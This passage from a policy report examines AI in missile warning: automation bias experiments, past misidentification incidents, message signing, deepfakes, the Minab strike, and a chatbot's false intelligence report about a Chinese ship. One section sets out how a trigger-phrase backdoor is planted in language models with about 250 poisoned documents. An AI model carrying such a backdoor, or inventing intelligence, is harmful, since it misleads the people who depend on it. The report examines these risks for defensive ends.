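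DIU requires confidence scores but does not state how vendors should prove that the scores are calibrated. It also asks for "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects when data are degraded. Poor data should normally lower a system's confidence. If buyers reward high scores in those conditions, vendors have a reason to supply them even when the evidence does not support them.

### Bias from past launches and labels

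An archive of past tracks is not a fair sample of future ones. It contains many launches from known test ranges and, in recent years, many short-range missiles from the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. It probably contains few long-range missiles fired without notice from an unusual part of the ocean. If a classifier learns that real missiles tend to come from familiar places, it will give a surprise submarine launch a lower score, even though such a launch leaves a leader the least time. Northrop says its program's features include speed, shape and altitude but has not published the full list, so outsiders can't tell whether location influences the result.

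The archive's labels may also be wrong, because somebody had to decide whether each track was real or false. If crews had dismissed a few faint but real launches as noise, the classifier would have learned to dismiss similar ones, and a test on the archive would count those dismissals as correct. The result Sodders reports can therefore show only that the software discarded no track that the archive labelled as real.

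Retraining can entrench such mistakes. Suppose the software hides a track, nobody examines it, and it enters the archive labelled as false. The next version then learns from the previous version's decision. DIU wants vendors to feed "decision-support analytics" into training models and favours automated retraining. Both could keep a system up to date, but engineers would need independent labels for a sample of the rejected tracks. Radar data could supply some of these labels, since a missile that the satellite software rejected might still appear on radar.

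### Disagreement hidden in one score

A single score can be the same whether two sensors give contradictory readings or both give inconclusive ones. With the illustrative sensors from the earlier worked example, if a working radar should detect the missile but finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.01 divided by 0.999, or about 0.01.

| Situation | Satellite likelihood ratio | Radar likelihood ratio | Combined |
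|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite reports a missile, radar finds nothing | 990 | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| Both sensors give a weak indication | 3.15 | 3.15 | 9.9 |

With prior odds of 1 to 100, both situations give a 9 percent probability of attack, but they call for different responses. If the sensors contradict each other, one of them is probably faulty, and the crew should find out which. If both readings are weak, the crew has no particular reason to suspect a fault and should wait for more data. An officer who receives only the 9 percent figure can't tell which response is right, and a machine that acts on a probability threshold will treat both situations alike.

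Richter and Tom see this danger in Chinese fusion designs. In the American case, DIU's provenance requirement could solve the problem if the display showed each sensor's reading beside the fused score. It would help much less if an analyst had to open a log to see the provenance, or if the alert went straight to another machine.

### Invented content and the Chinese ship

A language model can give a complete account of an event even when the evidence is incomplete. It produces a likely continuation of the text it has received, and a definite answer may be more likely than an admission that evidence is missing. That answer can read as fluently as an accurate one. False content of this kind is usually called a hallucination.

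In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, such an error reached military planning. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN investigation published on 18 September, described an intelligence report that circulated across the American military. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept the ship.

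The error began when an analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian version of CNN's story, notes that military officials trust reports in this format.

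Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The military called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

The whole account rests on unnamed sources, and some parts have more support than others. CNN's text, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), cites four people for the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them described the preparations for boarding, and two said that aircraft were airborne. Only one called the report "entirely false", and the same person said that it "almost started a war". The claim about a war is a judgement about what China might have done after a boarding that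 never took place. Other outlets repeated CNN's account and did not confirm it independently. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's requests for comment.

CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official said the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. One source called the error a hallucination and said it was not the only such case in the intelligence agencies. But the published facts are also consistent with the chatbot misreading an ambiguous entry in the manifest, or drawing a wrong conclusion from accurate sources. The remedy depends on the cause, because checking every statement against its source would expose an invented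 item but might not expose a bad inference.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because a finished report in the usual format looks like ordinary analysis and raises less doubt than a chatbot's answer on an analyst's screen. The report's readers apparently learned that AI had been used only when they investigated. A provenance record at the top, listing the chatbot and the documents behind its conclusion, would have given them a reason to check earlier. Intelligence specialists told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different rules, with no common standard for verifying the output. Some veteran officials also said that AI had increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly.

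The reported error did not involve a launch warning, a satellite or radar, and the officials had enough time to go back to the original report before anyone boarded the ship. A missile-warning crew has only minutes. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, argues that in such a short time the staff "can only believe what the machine delivers". That is too sweeping, since NORAD officers, who could check the sensor sites' own reports, rejected the false data of 1979 and 1980 within minutes. It would be much closer to the truth if the crew had only a fused assessment and no separate sensor reports to check.

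An error like the one about the ship could still affect launch confirmation by changing what officers believe before a sensor alert arrives. A false intelligence report about nuclear preparations would make a later false alarm more persuasive, as a real crisis does, even though the sensors worked no differently.

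## How well people check a machine's assessment

Armed forces usually guard against a wrong machine assessment by requiring a person to approve it. This is a safeguard only if the person is more likely to withhold approval when the machine is wrong than when it is right. An officer who approves every assessment adds no evidence, because the approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, the same as a duplicate sensor message.

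Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong alert, for example by confirming a launch that never happened. In an error of omission, a person misses an event because the machine gave no alert, for example when software has classified a real missile as noise. People can also ignore a reliable system, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

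### The cockpit experiments

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from flight simulators in the 1990s. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students who steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

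| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed | 2.44 of 6 (41%) | 0.18 of 6 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed | 3.92 of 6 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses overall | 88.67 of 100 | 83.68 of 100 |

The aid improved the overall score but introduced errors that the other students rarely made. Nearly a quarter of its users followed all six wrong instructions. They underestimated its accuracy, thinking on average that 82 percent of its instructions were right when 94 percent were. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more of the wrong instructions.

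Skitka then tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Telling students that they must verify each instruction had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the display. Such a prompt can become routine, as can the double button press that releases a missile message. Students whose training explained automation bias followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

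A second crew member did not help either. Students in this experiment missed 31 percent of unannounced events. If two people each missed that share independently, both would miss the same event about 10 percent of the time. The pairs may have done no better because both members relied on the same aid, although the co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to distract them.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. Researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

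Launch crews would need to do much better for their approval to count as strong evidence. In the earlier worked example, two independent sensor alerts in calm times gave a 50 percent probability of attack. Suppose a reviewer approves 99 percent of true assessments and 65 percent of false ones. The reviewer's approval then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 and raises the probability of attack to only 60 percent. If the reviewer approved 10 percent of false assessments instead, approval would raise the probability to 91 percent.

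In Skitka's task, as in missile warning, people receive the machine's message first and must then look for evidence against it. But the students had little at stake, and their aid failed far more often than an operational warning system should.

### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least AI background, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident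 in AI.

Switching was not always a mistake, because the experimenters randomised whether the advice was correct. Participants also got only 2.65 of five practice images right on average, barely better than guessing, so they had little reason to reject the advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right, which would understate how often people switch when it is wrong. For trials with wrong advice, the modelled rates are 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

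Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice images right compared with 52 percent for the public. The model adjusts for this, but the adjustment is based on only five practice images per person. In addition, the public took the test in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools.

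The evidence of widespread distrust in the same experiment is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. They write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but their total of 1,592 for the public is close to the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice. If they included all those rounds, people who gave the right answer first and kept it would count as rejecting the AI.

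Cadets were more willing to change their answers when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust, but the description was no guide to the accuracy of the advice, which the experimenters had randomised under both descriptions. A vendor's assurances could influence a warning crew in the same way.

Participants in both identification studies gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, which may have protected them from some errors. A warning crew normally sees the computer's track first. The cadets also worked alone, on still pictures, with only seconds for each. No published experiment appears to have had a missile-warning crew check a fused assessment.

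Evidence from real operations is harder to interpret. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that recommended bombing targets in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If that is correct, more careful reviewers would have changed little, because they would have applied the same policy.

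### When a person and a machine decide together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. In tasks with a fixed set of options, such as confirming or rejecting a report, this second gap was 0.27.

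In one of the pooled studies, for example, the AI was right 73 percent of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, while people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with its help. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine.

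As software gets better at classifying missile tracks, crews are more likely to lower average accuracy by intervening. But average accuracy is a poor measure of a safeguard against nuclear war because it gives needless delays and false confirmations equal weight. A government might accept many needless delays to prevent one false confirmation.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference in the pooled results. The confidence scores and transparent reasoning that the Pentagon wants from its fusion engine could help engineers trace a fault later, but these experiments give little reason to expect them to help crews catch more errors during an alarm.

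### Rare failures, false alarms and lost practice

People have little reason to keep checking a machine that seldom fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. If, for example, one fused assessment in 10,000 were wrong and an officer reviewed 20 in each of 180 shifts a year, the officer would see a wrong one about every 2.8 years and might change posts before seeing any. By contrast, Skitka's students met a failure about once in every eight events.

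Supervisors could insert simulated failures to keep crews alert, much as airport scanners show screeners images of fake weapons. But in 1979, simulated data on live screens caused a false alarm. Crews would need a reliable way to withdraw a test before anyone outside the room acted on it.

People who get frequent false alarms learn to ignore warnings. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less often with alerts about nearby aircraft as the share of false alerts rose. Their flying improved, perhaps because they gave the alerts less attention. Missile-warning staff see far more false tracks than real ones, so they have good reason to doubt any single track, but this doubt could become a habit and lead them to dismiss a real missile.

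Software that hides most false tracks would reduce this problem, but crews would get less practice at recognising false tracks and would still have to recognise the ones the software missed. The evidence for such a loss of skill comes from aviation. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reports that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking they need in unexpected situations. Regular training shifts without the filter could preserve warning crews' skills, though nobody has published a test of this.

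### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking warplane. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

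In the first official account, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the aircraft had been diving outside its normal air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty found that it had been climbing and stayed inside the corridor. Crew members also recalled a Mode II transponder signal, which would have indicated a military aircraft. The fact-checking site Snopes notes that the ship's consoles showed only Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use.

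The sensor data from the ship's Aegis combat system were correct and did not fit a diving attack, but the crew misread them under stress. The crew also took the airliner's silence as a hostile sign, although they had called it only on emergency frequencies, not those used by air traffic control. Kahn and colleagues go further than the evidence supports when they write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this, because a Mode III signal doesn't prove that an aircraft is civilian.

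Requiring human approval would not have prevented this error, because people misread the data. An automatic comparison might have helped by warning the captain that the aircraft his crew described as descending was climbing.

### The Patriot shootings, 2003

On 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The machine made the first mistake, misidentifying the Tornado as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars), according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*.

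Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the accident had no single cause. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had failed, although according to FlightGlobal it seemed to the men on board to be working normally. The British inquiry also criticised the Patriot system's criteria for classifying targets, its rules for opening fire and its crew's training.

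The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the Ministry of Defence, they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry found the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense". A person approved the shot, but the procedures allowed them to rely largely on the machine's classification.

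Horowitz and Kahn count two Patriot accidents in 2003, which killed three people in total. In one, a battery shot down a US Navy fighter on 2 April. They describe a combination of machine and human failures, made worse by an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

### What fusion changes for the reviewer

A good fused display could have helped the crew of the Vincennes by showing the aircraft's height, course and transponder signal together. But a display that showed only a label could repeat the Patriot error, because the crew would have nothing to compare it with. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where its data came from. The officers who planned to board the Chinese ship had the same problem, because the report did not disclose the chatbot's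 role.

Checking all the raw data would take reviewers too long in a large attack. If there were 200 tracks and each took three seconds to check, a full review would last ten minutes. In two minutes, a reviewer could check 40 tracks chosen at random. That sample would probably expose a fault affecting every track, but it would have only a 20 percent chance of including any particular false track.

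A better compromise would be to show one line for each type of sensor, stating what it detected and whether it was working properly. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* offers some indirect support, describing research in which people assessing job candidates made better use of AI when they saw several ratings instead of one overall score. However, hiring decisions are less urgent than missile warnings, and a warning crew might still look only at the fused result.

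### What makes a human check real

A reviewer needs separate evidence to judge more than whether the machine's answer seems plausible. NORAD's officers had such evidence in 1979 and 1980, when they could consult the sensor sites. But having the evidence is not enough, since Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions even though they had gauges they knew to be accurate. It might help if an officer recorded what the radar shows before seeing the fused assessment, but none of these experiments compared that order with the usual one.

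Extra time helps most when it brings new evidence. A short delay would have given the Patriot crew a clearer view of the flight path, and waiting for radar contact can do the same for a crew confirming a missile launch. Rereading the same satellite data for another minute would help much less. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched to AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave people less time and also made the aircraft harder to see, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time.

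Training that explains how automation misleads people has better experimental support, but Skitka's trained students still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. Training can do harm if it teaches crews to trust the system without showing them how it fails.

The reviewer must also have the authority to reject the machine's answer, as Petrov could when he reported the 1983 alarm as false. But many participants in the experiments accepted wrong advice even though they were free to reject it. Kahn and colleagues add that an organisation can cause errors by instructing staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. A human-on-the-loop system also limits the time the reviewer has to reject the answer.

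Penalties for expressing doubt are the least studied of these conditions. The closest experiments held people accountable for their results, with mixed effects. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that holding airline pilots accountable had no significant effect, though pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. They made more errors with an aid that was 60 percent reliable than with one that was 80 percent reliable, but holding them accountable removed the difference. In the hiring research, reminding people that they were responsible for the decision did not help.

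None of this evidence shows how officers act when they expect to suffer for doubting a warning. Strategic Command's error definitions for theatre warning create this kind of pressure because they favour releasing a doubtful report. For strategic warning, commanders could accept "uncertain" as an answer and judge officers on the evidence they had at the time. An officer with good reasons for doubt should not be punished, even if the attack proves real.

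### People also err and tire

Supporters of automation reply that people make mistakes too, especially when they are tired. The Vincennes shows how serious those mistakes can be, and removing the machine would often make matters worse. BrainFacts describes an experiment in which AI cut the error rate of 40 clinicians examining knee scans from 12.8 to 3.6 percent. Automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining errors, or less than two percentage points, so the AI prevented far more mistakes than it caused.

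That is a strong argument for using software to detect and sort missile tracks, because warning centres, like hospitals, have plenty of real cases to learn from. The argument is weaker for confirming a nuclear attack, because nobody can measure how accurate people or machines are at that task.

Software can also check people's work and keep watch through a night shift without getting tired. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the machine only the parts of a task it does better, instead of having both a person and a machine make the whole decision. Only three of the experiments they pooled assigned separate parts to the person and the machine in advance. The average gain in those experiments was 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few results it could easily be due to chance.

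## Keeping warning data verified and unaltered

A crew can test a fused assessment against the sensor reports only if those reports are sound. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, a Foreign Affairs essay that Dnes.bg published in Bulgarian, Dumbacher (2025) argues that people on critical national security conference calls should consider only verified and unaltered data. Both requirements matter because a sensor's message can reach a commander unaltered and still be false.

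| Question about a warning message | Name | What helps to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did it come from the sensor it names? | Authentication | A digital signature |
| Has it changed since the sensor sent it? | Data integrity | An error-detecting code for accidents, a signature for tampering |
| Where has it been, and what have people and software done to it? | Provenance | A record to which every handler adds an entry |
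| Is it true? | Accuracy | Independent evidence, such as a different type of sensor |

Cryptography helps with the first three questions but can't settle the last one.

### How a receiver detects an altered message

Suppose radar station 7 reports at 03:20 that it has detected no missiles. It sends this as the number 70320000, made up of the station, the time and a three-digit missile count. On the way, a fault or an intruder changes the count to 200, so the receiver gets 70320200.

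An error-detecting code is an extra number that the sender calculates from the message and sends with it. In a simple version, the station divides the message, treated as a number, by 31 and sends the remainder, say 3. If the receiver repeats the division and gets a different remainder, say 17, it rejects the message. Real systems often use a similar calculation on binary numbers. With a 32-bit code, about one in 4.3 billion randomly scrambled messages would pass.

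This check protects against accidental changes, but a forger who knows the rule can send 70320200 with the matching remainder of 17. A forger could also change only the count, to 31, because 70320031 leaves the same remainder as the original message.

A cryptographic hash can reveal whether a message has been altered by turning a message of any length into a fixed-length fingerprint, which is 256 bits long in one common standard. Changing a single digit of the message changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different message with the same fingerprint. But a forger can replace both the message and its fingerprint, so a hash alone works only if the receiver gets the original fingerprint through a channel the forger can't tamper with.

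A digital signature removes the need for that separate route. The station holds a private key, a secret number that should never leave its equipment, and receivers hold a matching public key. The process has five steps:

1. The station calculates the hash of its message.
2. It uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature.
3. It sends the message and the signature together.
4. The receiver calculates the hash of the message that arrived.
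5. The receiver uses the public key to check whether the signature fits that hash.

A miniature version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows the arithmetic. Here the remainder after division by 31 stands in for the hash. The station applies its private key by raising the hash to the seventh power, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. The original message has a hash of 3, and 3 to the seventh power is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 9, so the signature is 9. The receiver applies the public key by cubing the signature, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder.

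| | Original message | Altered message |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 70320000 | 70320200 |
| Stand-in for the hash | 3 | 17 |
| Signature received | 9 | 9 |
| Result of cubing the signature and dividing by 33 | 3 | 3 |
| Receiver's conclusion | Match, so accept | No match, so reject |

To forge a signature for the altered message, an intruder needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. With only 33 candidates, the intruder can soon find the answer, 8, by trial and error. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and nobody has a practical way to forge a signature without the private key. A large quantum computer could change that, so governments are moving to signature methods designed to resist quantum attacks.

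The receiver must also know that the public key belongs to station 7. A certificate, a statement signed by a trusted authority, links the key to the station. DIU wants its planned fusion engine to support certificate-based authentication "where needed", a phrase that doesn't specify which data feeds need it.

Even an unforgeable signature doesn't stop an intruder from recording a genuine message and sending it again later. If the station includes the time and a serial number in the part it signs, the receiver can reject repeats and messages that are too old.

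### Authentic messages that are wrong

A valid signature is evidence of who sent a message, not of whether its content is true. In 1983, Soviet satellites reported sunlight on clouds as missile launches, and signatures on those reports would have been valid.

An adversary can also deliberately mislead a sensor, for example with decoys that look like warheads on radar. Dual phenomenology makes this harder because the adversary would have to deceive a satellite and a radar at once, although a real rocket without a weapon could deceive both.

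Where the data is signed also matters. If the device with the faulty chip in 1980 had signed its own messages, the false missile counts would have carried valid signatures. If the sensors had signed the data, rechecking those signatures at the command posts would have shown that the counts did not match what the sensors sent.

Authentic exercise data can reach live displays by mistake, as it did in 1979. Engineers can give exercise equipment separate keys that live displays do not accept, so misrouted exercise data fails the signature check. But supervisors could then no longer insert simulated failures into live displays to keep crews alert. They would need either a separate training display or a special key that adds a hidden exercise label and lets them withdraw the test immediately.

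### Intruders and suppliers

An intruder who controls a signing device can produce valid signatures for false messages. Intruders can also tamper with a supplier's software before the supplier signs it. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had put malicious code into an update of network-management software from SolarWinds, an American company. SolarWinds had signed the update before the tampering was discovered, so customers' computers correctly verified that it came from SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

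Little public evidence exists about the cybersecurity of NC3. GAO reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one test, two people gained access within an hour and full control within a day. These findings are old, and GAO did not name the systems, so outsiders can't tell whether any belonged to NC3. US law requires the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to assess the cyber resilience of nuclear command and control every year, but those assessments are not public.

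### False images and fake voices

A false satellite photograph of missile launchers leaving their base could lead officers to expect an attack, even though a photograph can't confirm that a missile is in flight. Officers could compare it with a picture from another satellite, but they might have to wait hours for one to pass over the site.

A satellite operator can digitally sign its images, which lets a recipient check that an image came from that operator and hasn't changed. People who share images on social media often crop or recompress them, after which the signature no longer matches, so a missing or broken signature is weak evidence of forgery.

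The possibility of forgery also gives people a reason to dismiss real images. According to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, President Trump suggested, without giving evidence, that imagery showing fragments of an American missile at a bombed Iranian school could be "AI generated". A leader who distrusts genuine warning data in the same way could miss a real attack.

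Deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos, images or recordings, can reach leaders without passing through the warning system. Dumbacher cites a 2022 video from the war in Ukraine that showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and a 2023 broadcast in which Vladimir Putin appeared to announce full mobilisation. She worries that a leader who has just seen such a video might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack. An American president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone.

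Someone also imitated US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to seek information from his counterparts, according to the Lowy Institute. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Herbert Lin presented three hypothetical scenarios in which AI contaminates intelligence and confuses signals between nuclear powers. Polina Sinovets argued in the Bulletin that Russian disinformation about a "dirty bomb" in October 2022, including deepfakes, risked a war with NATO. These works show how such a crisis might develop, but none describes a deepfake that entered a missile-warning system.

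Dumbacher's rule would keep unverified videos out of the conference call, but the president may already have seen one on a phone, and it could raise the president's estimate of the odds of an attack even if no one mentioned it on the call. It would help for an officer to ask what else the president had seen and to say whether anyone had confirmed it.

A strict version of the rule would also exclude useful evidence. Dumbacher expects officials to look at foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news when they try to confirm an attack. Such material can expose a false alarm, but officials can rarely authenticate it in a few minutes. They could report it separately as unverified and not count it as confirmation of a launch.

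### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also use data poisoning, planting examples in an AI system's training data so that the model learns behaviour its developers don't want. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make the largest datasets the hardest to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (fragments of text). The training data included documents they had added, in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish.

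About 250 such documents were enough at every model size to make the model produce gibberish when it encountered the phrase, but 100 did not work reliably. For the largest model, 250 documents were about 0.00016 percent of the training text. Because the model behaved normally without the phrase, ordinary tests could easily miss the problem.

During fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular task, the number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the data. An armed force would probably fine-tune a commercial model before using it to read intelligence reports. It would then have to trust both the company's original data and the data it added itself.

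Souly and colleagues did not establish that the pattern continues above 13 billion parameters, and leading models are much larger. Gibberish is also simple to teach and easy to notice. Teaching a model to describe a harmless launch as an attack, in otherwise normal prose, might take many more documents. The researchers also placed the documents in the training data themselves, whereas an attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

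The experiments concerned language models, so they do not show how many false examples would corrupt a program that classifies missile tracks. Outsiders can't add tracks directly to a classified archive as they can add pages to the web, but an insider or a contractor might be able to. An adversary might also add false tracks indirectly, by deceiving the sensors while they collect the data.

In May 2025, American, British, Australian and New Zealand security agencies published joint guidance on AI data security. They recommended that developers record where their data came from, use hashes to detect changes in storage and transit, and sign authorised revisions with quantum-resistant methods. They also warned that web pages can change after somebody has approved them for a dataset. A hash recorded at approval exposes such a change but does not help if the page was already poisoned by then.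 The guidance covers AI systems in general and sets no specific standard for missile warning.

### Stale data and the strike on Minab

Authentic and unaltered data can also be out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm in war, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the total at 182.

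The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main American target database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, commercial satellite images showed new walls and entrances separating the school from the military area by about 2017. Images from the following year showed a football field and markings for children's activities.

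An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the information never reached commanders because the analyst's tool had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's report that the Pentagon's target-development software repeatedly alerted commanders that some of their intelligence was old and needed to be verified again. Two sources told CNN that senior commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

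Accounts of AI's role in the Iran school strike appear to conflict. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found over-reliance on AI among the causes. The software was the Maven Smart System, which *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes as an "AI-powered data-fusion and decision-support program".

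These accounts can all be right. The wrong label was years old, so Maven did not create it. But according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, some staff expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence. Confidence in the label remained high while intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target. Their approvals added little evidence because the reviewers all relied on the same outdated record.

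Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that Palantir later built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

It isn't clear whether AI proposed the school as a target. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. Neither account establishes that Claude suggested the school, and no published evidence shows that AI decided to attack it. Agahi presents the case as an example of people relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence, which fits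 the evidence better than the idea that AI made the decision.

The Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October 2026. Officials intended to wait until after the elections at the earliest, according to the Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what is known about the inquiry therefore comes from unnamed officials. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in the strike.

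In missile warning, a position report is out of date within seconds because the missile keeps moving. A sensor's status can also be out of date. If a display still lists a failed radar as working, the radar's lack of detections looks like evidence against an attack.

Software can show the age of every report and stop counting an old one as confirmation until the sensor renews it. This would be a stronger safeguard than the Minab alerts, which commanders could ignore. But during a real attack, the software could also discard valid warnings from sensors that stopped reporting because a missile destroyed them. The display should keep the last report and its age visible even after the report no longer counts as confirmation.

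### What the remedies cost

Most of the technical checks take little time. Resolving a failed check can take much longer.

| Remedy | Errors it can expose | Time added to a warning | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed data from sensor to display | Faults and tampering along the way | Under a second on a fast link, several seconds on a slow one | A key or clock problem can make a genuine message fail |
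| Preserved raw records | Mistakes by processing software | None unless someone needs to examine them | Crews need the skill and time to read them |
| Source labels in summaries | Double counting and unsupported statements | A few seconds of reading | Every program must preserve the labels |
| Separate channels | A fault or intrusion in one channel | None while they agree | Duplicate equipment, and delay when they disagree |
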